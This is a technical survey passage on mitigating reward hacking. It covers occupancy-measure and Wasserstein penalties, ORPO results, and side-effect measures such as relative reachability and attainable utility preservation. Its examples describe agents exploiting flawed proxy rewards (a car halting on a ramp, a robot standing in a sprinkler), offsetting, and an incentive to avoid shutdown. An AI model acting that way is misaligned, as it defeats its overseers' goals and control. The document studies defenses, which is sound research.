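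Suppose an agent maintains a server and sometimes deletes the only backup by mistake. The chance of this at each step is 0.1% under the reference policy and 1% under a new policy. After 100 steps, the backup has a 90% chance of surviving under the reference and a 37% chance under the new policy. At γ = 0.99, the discounted share of time without a backup is 9% under the reference and 50% under the new policy. The reverse KL between the policies' action probabilities averages 0.007 nats per step, while the reverse KL between their state occupancies is 0.55 nats.

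Part of this gap comes from averaging. The discounted sum of the action KLs is 0.71 nats, and such a sum is never smaller than the KL between the occupancy measures. A designer could therefore allow for long episodes by raising β. But no value of β makes an action penalty depend on the actions' consequences. A policy that instead used a harmless alternative command in 1% of steps, up from 0.1%, would have an average action KL of 0.014 nats. That is twice the average for the policy that deletes backups, because the agent can delete a backup only once but can use the harmless command repeatedly.

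Laidlaw and colleagues give a similar example from a simulation of diabetes treatment. One policy usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, but the patient's typical glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

### A lower bound on true reward

*Correlated Proxies* uses a theorem to argue for state distances. The theorem starts from r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the reference. A reward counts as a proxy only if r is above zero. A learned reward can easily meet this condition. If its mean squared error under the reference is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9.

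Measure each reward's gain over the reference in standard deviations under the reference. The theorem states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² compares the state-action occupancy measures. (Laidlaw and colleagues define χ² without the ½, as do the figures below.) The bound applies only to policies that never visit a state-action pair the reference never visits.

The proof takes three steps:

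1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference, and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't predict, and its variance is 1 − r².
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the earlier bound on a reward model's error. Moving from the reference to the new policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²).
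3. The remainder's average under the new policy is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the penalty is 0.6. A proxy gain of 0.8 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25. Lowering r increases the factor 1/r, but it also raises the penalty enough to weaken the guarantee. At χ² = 1, the proxy gain can't exceed 1, so the largest guaranteed true gain is 0.5 at r = 0.8 and 0.15 at r = 0.3.

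Multiplying through by constants turns the bound into a training objective:

maximize proxy reward − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference. The bound is zero for the reference, so a policy that maximizes the objective exactly can't have a lower true reward than the reference. But its true reward might not be higher either. Laidlaw and colleagues construct tasks where some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, but the bound never rises above zero.

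Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound by finding the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. If G is the proxy gain, the true gain is at least

rG − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

In the example, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.25 to 0.28. Both bounds cross zero at the same proxy gain, 0.6, so the tighter bound guarantees more improvement but doesn't show that any additional policy is safe.

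### Why action penalties lack this guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty based on the average f-divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward, however the designer scales it. Their counterexample has four states, and the table shows it for r = 0.5 and γ = 0.99.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference's visits | New policy's visits |
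|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| B | −1 | −1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| C | 1 | −1 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| D | −1 | 1 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The proxy and true rewards correlate because they agree in A and B, where the agent's actions have no effect. The agent's only possible move is from C to D, where the proxy is backward, and it can never return. The reference policy makes this move in 1% of its steps in C, and the new policy does so in 2%. That small change raises the proxy reward by 0.083 and lowers the true reward by the same amount.

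The average action KL is 0.0003 nats, so β would have to exceed about 250 for the penalty to outweigh the proxy gain. With γ = 0.999 and moves in 0.1% and 0.2% of steps, the visits hardly change, but β would have to exceed about 2,600. The theorem's √((1 − r²) χ²) is 0.14 in both cases, which is enough to outweigh the proxy gain.

The impossibility proof shows that for any fixed action penalty, there is a task long enough that the penalty fails. A designer who knows the task's length can choose a stronger penalty, but that also discourages harmless changes.

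### How ORPO estimates the distance

The policy network outputs action probabilities directly, whereas occupancy measures depend on every route by which an agent could reach a state. Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO) uses a second network, a discriminator, to estimate the ratio between two policies' occupancy measures. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2023) introduced the method, and *Correlated Proxies* developed the χ² version.

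In each round, ORPO runs both the policy and the reference and trains the discriminator to tell which one produced each state-action pair. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d(s, a) = log(μ_π/μ_ref), the log density ratio. The algorithm uses these outputs to estimate χ², then trains the policy on the adjusted reward

proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · e^d(s, a)

The policy therefore loses reward for visiting states that the reference seldom visits. For a KL penalty, the subtracted term is λd(s, a).

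The theorem assumes exact ratios, but ORPO trains the policy using a discriminator's estimates. If the true ratio for a state is 1,000 and the estimate is 10, the penalty there is a hundredth of what it should be, and the policy can gain by visiting that state. Laidlaw and colleagues checked the discriminator on the glucose task and found that its output closely matched the exact log ratio. However, Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies still visited some state-action pairs that the reference rarely or never visits, which they attribute to too few discriminator updates per round. Training the discriminator longer greatly reduced those visits and improved worst-case reward.

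More training may not be enough. Liu and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the sampling error can take 16 times as much data. The bound covers the average error over the reference's visits, so errors could still be large in states the reference rarely visits. ORPO also clips the penalty on each visit to keep training stable, so a high enough proxy reward could outweigh the penalty. Making the clipping limit ten times larger or smaller had little effect on Laidlaw and colleagues' results, but removing it caused numerical errors that stopped training.

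### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments with different flaws in the proxy:

- **Traffic:** With average speed as the proxy and no penalty, a car stops on the on-ramp forever so that highway traffic can move faster.
- **Pandemic:** The policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose:** The policy gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
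- **RLHF:** A reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- **Tomatoes:** A robot in a small grid world should water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient tested for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

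| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
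| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Glucose control gives the clearest evidence for measuring distance on states. Action penalties prevented the disaster seen without a penalty, but they did not beat the reference at any coefficient. State-action χ² achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. State-action KL did almost as well, so in this task the choice between actions and states mattered much more than the choice between KL and χ².

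Results in the other environments are less clear-cut. In the pandemic task, KL on states did best, ahead of both forms of χ², but achieved only about a fifth of the available improvement. In traffic, χ² on states alone barely beat the reference and did worse than either action penalty. This may be partly because the state-only theorem requires rewards that don't depend on the action, and Liu and colleagues list acceleration among the traffic rewards. State-action χ² did best in traffic, but only by a small margin over the action penalties.

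The tomato result probably overstates how well the method works. Laidlaw and colleagues made that reference policy by training a policy on the true reward and adding 10% random actions, so staying near it gave the new policy information about the true reward. The table also understates KL's performance there. The full results include medians of 7.62 for state KL and 7.32 for state-action KL at another coefficient, both still well below χ².

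In RLHF, χ² had a median win rate of 52.8% against the reference, only slightly higher than KL's 51.5%. The two differed more in reliability. One KL run ended with a win rate of 12%, while every χ² run stayed between 52% and 54%. χ² also beat the reference across a hundredfold range of coefficients, compared with only about a threefold range for KL.

The code for these RLHF runs adds the KL estimator k3 directly to the loss, which on average gives the gradient of forward KL, as Tang and Munos showed. The same calculation for the χ² term gives the gradient of χ² (with the ½) plus forward KL. The experiment therefore seems to have compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and χ², so it doesn't establish how χ² compares with a correctly computed reverse KL penalty.

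### Can a designer find the right coefficient?

The best coefficients in the table come from comparing true rewards, which a designer wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues criticize this choice and instead select r by the expected reward in the worst case. The theorem gives a formula for λ, but the formula depends on r, and choosing r also requires some knowledge of the true reward.

A poorly chosen penalty coefficient (λ) can undo the benefit. In glucose control, state-action χ² scored −47.5 at λ = 0.01, but −164.0 at 0.0005 and −113.3 at 0.05, both worse than the reference policy's −72.6. In theory, a very strong penalty should return the policy to the reference's score, so the result at 0.05 suggests that errors in the estimated distance or in training also lowered the score.

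Sometimes no penalty coefficient λ ranks the best policy first. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, compared three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe reference, a policy that hacked the proxy and one trained on the true reward. They checked whether any λ would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. If the best policy is far from the reference, a penalty strong enough to rule out the hack may rule out the best policy too.

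When the policies were random in proportion to their estimated values, a suitable λ existed for all ten runs in one grid world and for none in the other three. When the policies took a random action 5% of the time, a suitable λ existed in 60%, 40%, 30% and 0% of runs across the four grid worlds for the square root of χ², and in 40%, 50%, 0% and 0% for KL. The test covers only these three policies, so a penalty that fails it could still lead to an intermediate policy that improves on the reference without hacking.

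### From chatbots to agents

For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, action and state distances are identical. Prompts come from a dataset, so both policies receive each prompt with the same probability. The probability of a prompt-response pair is the prompt's probability times the response's probability given the prompt, so the prompt's probability cancels in the density ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues also consider the case where each token is a separate action and the state is the text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the KL between occupancy measures equals the discounted sum of the KLs at each token.

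For agents trained over several turns or with tools, whether the distance on actions differs from the distance on states depends on what counts as a state. In the formal setup of *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the agent chooses each action from its entire history, and the environment replies at random. The replies have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel in the KL calculation. Each history records exactly one sequence of actions and replies. If the state is the full history, the two KL distances are therefore equal, even for an agent that uses tools.

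*TRACE* (2026) describes a common training objective that penalizes the KL over the complete run, including tool calls. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the KL over a whole conversation splits into separate KLs at each state. Such a penalty adds up small changes over a long task, but it treats two transcripts as different states even if they leave a server in the same condition.

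The two distances differ if the state describes the condition of the world but not how the agent got there. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) explains one possible benefit of measuring distance on states. When an agent makes a mistake that its expert demonstrations don't cover, a constraint on actions gives it no guidance on what to do next. A constraint on occupancy measures favors actions that lead back to states the experts visited. This requires a state that leaves out the full history, because a transcript that contains a mistake will never again match one that doesn't.

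Recent work on language-model agents addresses related problems but doesn't test a state distance to a trusted reference. *RTPO* (2026) argues that clipping each token's probability ratio doesn't correct policy drift in long tasks when the training data come from outdated policies. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) bounds the difference between two policies' occupancy measures within a turn, but it starts both policies from the same history, so the bound doesn't cover drift between turns.

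*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalizes what the agent encounters, by reducing its reward when it sees the same observation again. In one text game, the agent trained with the penalty succeeded in 8 steps, while the agent trained without it failed after 50 steps, 31 of which returned the message "Nothing happens." The penalty doesn't compare the agent with a reference policy, so it offers no protection against a flawed reward.

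A developer using ORPO with a software agent would have to decide which facts about the computer to include in the state. If the state left out file permissions, the agent could change them without penalty. Recording every file's exact contents would make almost every state unique, and the discriminator could then distinguish the policy from the reference by trivial details such as timestamps.

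## What changes when the distance counts similar outputs as close?

A Wasserstein penalty stays small when a policy replaces one output with a similar one, no matter how rarely the reference policy produces the new output. This allows harmless rewording, but it also lets the policy exploit flaws in how the reward scores outputs similar to ordinary ones.

If "kitten" and "table" are equally likely under the reference, moving 0.30 of probability from "cat" to either word produces the same f-divergence. With the word distances used earlier, the Wasserstein distance is 0.06 for a move to "kitten" and 0.30 for a move to "table", because "kitten" is closer to "cat".

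### The optimal policy

The penalized objective has a simple solution because we can choose the transport plan directly. Let P(y, y′) be the probability that the policy takes from y′ under the reference and gives to y. Summing over y′ gives the policy's probability of y, so the problem is to

maximize Σ P(y, y′) · [R(y) − β c(y, y′)]

The plan must distribute exactly π_ref(y′) of probability from each y′, so each y′ is a separate problem. All of its probability should go to the output y with the highest R(y) − β c(y, y′). An output keeps its probability only if no other output's reward exceeds its own by more than β times the distance between them. Song, He and colleagues (2023) prove this for updates to a policy that chooses among finitely many actions in *Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods*.

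The rule does not depend on the reference probability of the output that gains probability. Under an f-divergence, the optimal policy multiplies that reference probability by a density ratio, which usually helps keep rare outputs rare. Under a Wasserstein penalty, an output that the reference never produces can receive all the probability of its neighbors. The penalty per unit of probability moved between two outputs also stays constant, however much is moved.

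The penalty guarantees that optimization won't lower the true reward if the reward model's error changes gradually enough between outputs. Suppose the error (proxy reward minus true reward) changes by at most L per unit of distance. The policy's average error then exceeds the reference's by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them. The optimal policy raises the average proxy reward by at least β times that distance, so its average true reward can't be lower than the reference's if β is at least L. A single abrupt error can break this guarantee, however rare the output is under the reference.

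The same mathematics describes attacks on classifiers. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) replace the reward with a classifier's loss in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. The optimum then changes each input into a nearby one that the classifier handles badly, and they train the classifier on these changed inputs to make it more robust. Reinforcement learning with a Wasserstein penalty runs a similar search against the reward model.

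Reward models have abrupt errors near ordinary text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models with 28 kinds of edits that should not change which of two responses is better. Swapping the format of the final answers to mathematics problems cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A policy that learns only a favored format does little harm, but the same flaw can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on difficult chat questions, from 16.6 points to 8.7. Such training makes the reward change more gradually, as the guarantee requires.

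### How one cost can switch an exploit on

The earlier three-response example shows how much the result depends on the costs. The reference probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the proxy rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, but the third response is actually worthless. We set β to 1 and the cost between the first and second responses to 0.3. Each row of the table changes one cost from the row above.

| Cost, first to third | Cost, second to third | First | Second | Third | Proxy reward | True reward |
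|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, moving the first response's probability to the second is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and moving it to the third is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The policy therefore moves it to the second, which raises the true reward from 0.245 to 0.495. When the penalty for moving it to the third response falls below 0.8, all of that probability goes there instead, and the improvement disappears. In the last row, the second response's probability also moves to the third, and the true reward falls to zero.

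Making the third response rarer hardly helps here, though it nearly eliminated the exploit under reverse KL. With a reference probability of one in a million, the third response would still get half the probability in the second row and all of it in the third row.

A β between 1.25 and 1.67 would prevent the exploit in both rows and still allow the useful change. But if the distance from the first response to the third were 0.5, no β would do both, because any β low enough to allow the useful change would make the exploit more attractive.

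### From robot control to language models

Researchers used Wasserstein penalties in control tasks before applying them to language models. *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) included one in a framework for learning from a fixed dataset, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) used one in the same setting. *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies* (2022) used related distances to limit how far each update could move a policy with continuous actions.

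Song and colleagues also limited each update, using the previous version of the policy as the reference. On a small test problem, KL did slightly better than Wasserstein when they estimated the value of actions from 1,000 samples, but Wasserstein did better with 250 or 100. They attribute Wasserstein's advantage with fewer samples to the threshold in the optimal rule, because estimation errors don't affect the policy unless they exceed β times the distance.

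They chose the distances between actions separately for each task. In one grid world, for example, moving left and moving right were 1 apart, and each was 4 away from picking something up. A language model's vocabulary has too many pairs of tokens for anyone to set these distances by hand, so Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), the method of Na and colleagues, uses the distance between token embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens. At each position in a response, WPR compares the two models' next-token probabilities.

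Computing an exact Wasserstein distance at every token would be too slow, so WPR subtracts (1/λ) times the entropy of the transport plan from the cost. This favors plans that spread probability out, and a larger λ brings the result closer to the exact distance. The entropy term also makes the switch in the three-response example more gradual. At λ = 100 and a cost of 0.81 from the first response to the third, 27% of the first response's probability would go to the third, whereas the exact rule would send none.

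The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the smoothed plan by repeated rescaling:

1. Compute K = exp(−λc) for every pair of tokens, so that close pairs have large entries.
2. Multiply each row by a factor u that makes it sum to the policy's probability for that token.
3. Multiply each column by a factor v that makes it sum to the reference's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, because each one disturbs the other's sums.
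5. Set φ = (1/λ) log u for each token, and subtract βφ from the reward when the policy uses that token.

(Na and colleagues print a minus sign in the formula for φ, which contradicts their own derivation and would reverse the penalty.)

The dual variable φ of the transport problem gives the rate at which the distance rises as the policy uses a token more often, relative to other tokens. Policy B in the original cat example moved probability from "cat" to "kitten", which are 0.2 apart. Without smoothing, φ is 0.2 higher for "kitten" than for "cat", and this gap stays the same even if the policy uses "kitten" more. The corresponding gap in the KL penalty is already 1.95 and would keep growing.

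Two shortcuts make WPR practical. It stores distances only from each token to its 512 nearest neighbors and treats other tokens as infinitely far away. It also keeps only the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the sampled token, and lumps the rest together. Training took 2.5% longer than with KL, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

### How WPR compared with six other penalties

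Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, on TL;DR and on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of conversations. For each penalty, they tried eight values of β and reported the best model. GPT-4o then compared that model's responses with those of the starting model and of the model trained with reverse KL. The table gives the win rates.

| Penalty | TL;DR, against start | TL;DR, against reverse KL | HH-RLHF, against start | HH-RLHF, against reverse KL |
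|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.848 | – | 0.828 | – |
| Forward KL | 0.316 | 0.040 | 0.808 | 0.564 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.540 | 0.204 | 0.744 | 0.424 |
| α-divergence, halfway between the KLs | 0.724 | 0.304 | 0.792 | 0.524 |
| Total variation | 0.364 | 0.052 | 0.748 | 0.376 |
| χ² | 0.904 | 0.540 | 0.796 | 0.344 |
| Wasserstein | 0.924 | 0.608 | 0.852 | 0.616 |

Wasserstein did best in every column. But each win rate comes from five samples of 50 prompts, so its standard error is about three percentage points, not counting variation between training runs. With 7-billion-parameter models on TL;DR, Wasserstein's win rate against reverse KL was only 0.532, about one standard error above 0.5. On 5,000 programming problems, a test that did not rely on GPT-4o, Wasserstein solved 8.8% on the first attempt and reverse KL solved 8.3%.

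The very low scores for some f-divergences may come from an error in the gradient. The published objective subtracts β f(u)/u from the reward, where u is the density ratio. If the code treats this term as a plain number, the gradient is wrong in the same way as when k3 is put in the reward. Under forward KL, policy A in the cat example would then receive a penalty of 5.5 for "table", which it already produces too rarely, and a bonus of 0.29 for "cat", so training would push the policy further from the reference. This fits the results on HH-RLHF, where forward KL did best at β = 0.0001, the smallest value tested. Reverse KL and Wasserstein do not have this problem for single tokens, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

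It is also unclear how much WPR's penalty depends on similarity. Na and colleagues report that the trained models' ten most likely next tokens were on average 3.6 to 3.8 apart in the embedding space. If the costs use the same units, a typical entry of K at λ = 100 is about e^(−360), and the ten Sinkhorn rounds used for TL;DR are too few for such small entries to matter. Each round after the first would add (1/λ) log(π/π_ref) to φ, so the penalty would be mostly a KL penalty. With the β chosen for TL;DR, the effective KL coefficient would be 0.0045, close to the 0.005 that worked best for reverse KL. The Wasserstein and KL penalties also had a correlation of 0.92 during training. However, Na and colleagues report that the algorithm converged and that WPR gave only a small penalty for a near-synonym, so their code may rescale the distances.

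None of these experiments tested reward hacking directly, for example by tracking scores from the proxy and a stronger reward model as the policy moved away from the reference. A high win rate is some evidence against severe hacking, but GPT-4o may make the same mistakes as the reward model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report less overoptimization than with existing methods, but they use the Wasserstein distance differently. They use it to define a set of plausible rewards around the learned one, then limit how far the policy can fall short of the best policy for any reward in that set.

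### Who decides which outputs are similar?

In WPR, token embeddings determine which substitutions receive only a small penalty, although nobody designed the embeddings to reflect the consequences of a mistake. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, and opposites often appear in the same contexts. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) calls this the antonym paradox and gives "hot" and "cold" as an example. "Safe" and "unsafe" might be close for the same reason. If they are, a modest error in the reward model could make the policy replace one with the other.

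The model may still represent the difference. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that the cosine similarity of word pairs barely distinguished synonyms from antonyms in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. Yet a simple classifier trained on Llama's internal activations identified antonyms with up to 98% accuracy. A designer might therefore get better costs from a trained classifier than from raw distances, although WPR would need them for a very large number of token pairs.

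Changing how distance was measured had only modest effects in Na and colleagues' experiments. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance raised the TL;DR win rate against reverse KL from 0.608 to 0.644. Using embeddings from the 7-billion-parameter model to train the smaller one lowered it to 0.556. These tests measured the general quality of summaries, so they provide little evidence about rare substitutions with serious consequences.

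Designers can also correct the embeddings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes counter-fitting, which pushes antonyms apart and pulls synonyms together. The method requires a list of such pairs prepared in advance, and even a complete list would not account for context. The distance between "cat" and "kitten" is the same in a picture caption as in a veterinary prescription, where the choice of word could determine the dose.

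Another option is to compare representations of whole responses. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, point out that "Hi there" and "Hit there" are almost the same as text but very different in meaning. Their method, GANPO, runs the policy and the reference model on the same responses and penalizes differences between their final hidden states, which a discriminator learns to detect. Adding this penalty to DPO raised Gemma2-2B's length-adjusted win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 27.8% to 29.7%. The discriminator's scores also remained correlated with a stronger reward model's on very random text, while an ordinary reward model's scores did not. But that test did not optimize a policy against the discriminator, so it doesn't show whether a policy could exploit flaws in it. Jiang and colleagues also warn that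 if the reference model represents meaning badly, GANPO may constrain the policy to do the same.

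## How do reachability and attainable utility measure an agent's impact?

Relative reachability and attainable utility measure how much an agent's actions change what it could do afterward. Both compare these options with those under a baseline rather than a trusted policy.

### A vase in the way

A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase that stands on the shortest path. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares this robot with one that has to make an omelette. Both act irreversibly, but the first could go around the vase, while the second has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would protect the vase but also rule out the omelette, however much reward it earned.

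They use a penalty instead. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s_next; s′)

where s_next is the state that the action leads to, s′ is a baseline state and d measures how far the first deviates from the second. If breaking something costs 0.5 and walking around the vase costs 0.1, the robot walks around. If the omelette is worth 10, the robot breaks the eggs.

The designer has to choose both a baseline and a deviation measure. A bad choice of either can make the agent behave worse than it would with no penalty.

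### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a customer who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which they call interference.

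Software agents can face a similar problem. If an agent edits a file and a colleague then edits it, putting back the saved original restores the starting state but erases the colleague's work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) confirmed this in controlled tests. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's changes when they were in a separate paragraph, but it left overlapping edits unresolved.

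The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving the sushi alone. But if the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the belt, the vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact, because it breaks in the baseline. Once the agent has collected the reward, it can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. This is called offsetting.

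In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. It compares each action with doing nothing for that step, starting from the agent's current situation. The agent incurs a penalty for the rescue once, when it acts, and gains nothing by undoing it later.

A one-step comparison misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates doing nothing from both states and compares the two futures.

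Rollouts don't solve every case. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. Unless the agent closes the door, wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. A penalty on all changes, good or bad, would even penalize the agent for closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer the inaction baseline that runs from the start.

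Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise baseline is satisfactory. Offsetting is useful when it undoes a step taken on the way to a goal, such as opening a door, but harmful when it undoes the goal itself, such as saving the vase. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. A designer could stop the agent from returning the vase to the belt by rewarding it for as long as the task stays done, but this would also give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

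Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver stops steering, so under the stepwise baseline the default outcome is always a wrecked car. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving the car would then incur no penalty for spilling coffee in it. Following the road would be a better baseline, but such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

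### From reversibility to relative reachability

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and one the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. At γ = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting there.

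A simple way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent can still return to the baseline. The unreachability penalty does this with 1 − R(s; s′), where R(s; s′) is the reachability of the baseline state s′ from the current state s. Breaking one vase already makes the baseline unreachable, so the penalty reaches its maximum of 1, and breaking a hundred vases doesn't increase it. If a task requires an irreversible change, such as breaking an egg, the penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage.

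Relative reachability considers every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss in reachability:

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x))

The sum runs over all n states x, and states that have become easier to reach count as zero.

For example, a robot can move between the hall and kitchen of a home, and a vase stands in the hall. There are four states, because the robot can be in either room and the vase can be intact or broken. The robot starts in the hall with the vase intact. The table shows undiscounted reachability if the robot does nothing and if it breaks the vase.

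| State | After doing nothing | After breaking the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen, vase intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hall, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen, vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot can no longer reach two of the four states, so the penalty is 0.5. Walking into the kitchen would carry no penalty, because the robot can walk back. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and changing rooms or breaking the vase takes one step, the penalty is 0.475 for breaking the vase and 0.07 for walking into the kitchen. Discounting adds a small penalty for changes that take time to reverse.

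Relative reachability also becomes less sensitive as the damage grows. With a hundred vases, each either intact or broken, breaking the first removes half of all reachable states, and breaking the second removes half of what remains. Without discounting, the penalty for ten broken vases is 0.999, so breaking an eleventh adds only 0.0005. This happens because the average gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, perhaps using human feedback.

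### Attainable utility

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary rewards. These are goals the agent isn't pursuing but could pursue. For each auxiliary reward R_i, let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. The penalty adds up the changes relative to doing nothing, which is called the no-op action:

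Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

The agent then trains on

R(s, a) − β · Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, no-op)

Dividing by the total attainable utility after a no-op makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. (This version requires positive auxiliary rewards.)

The designer doesn't have to know the true reward or include it in the set. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many products harder to manufacture, probably including the ones its owner will want. Preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals may therefore preserve the ability to pursue the right one.

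Krakovna and colleagues show that both penalties have the same general form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σ w_x · f(V_x(s′) − V_x(s))

Here V_x(s) is the amount of value of type x that the agent could obtain from state s, w_x is a weight, and f converts a difference in value into a penalty.

| Measure | Kinds of value x | Weight | f(difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Reaching each state | 1 / number of states | max(0, difference) |
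| Attainable utility | Each auxiliary reward | 1 / number of rewards | Absolute difference |

A designer can mix these choices, for instance by penalizing only losses in attainable utility. The choice of f matters when an action makes the agent more capable. Suppose a robot picks up a master key, which raises the utility it could attain under one auxiliary reward from 0.2 to 0.9. A penalty based on the absolute difference is 0.7, while one that counts only losses is zero. Turner and colleagues' scaling would divide the 0.7 by the no-op value of 0.2, giving a penalty of 3.5 before multiplying by β.

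Turner and colleagues penalize gains in attainable utility as well as losses, so that the agent is discouraged from avoiding shutdown. If someone would switch the agent off when it did nothing, hiding would raise its attainable utility relative to doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing the absolute change also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

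### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

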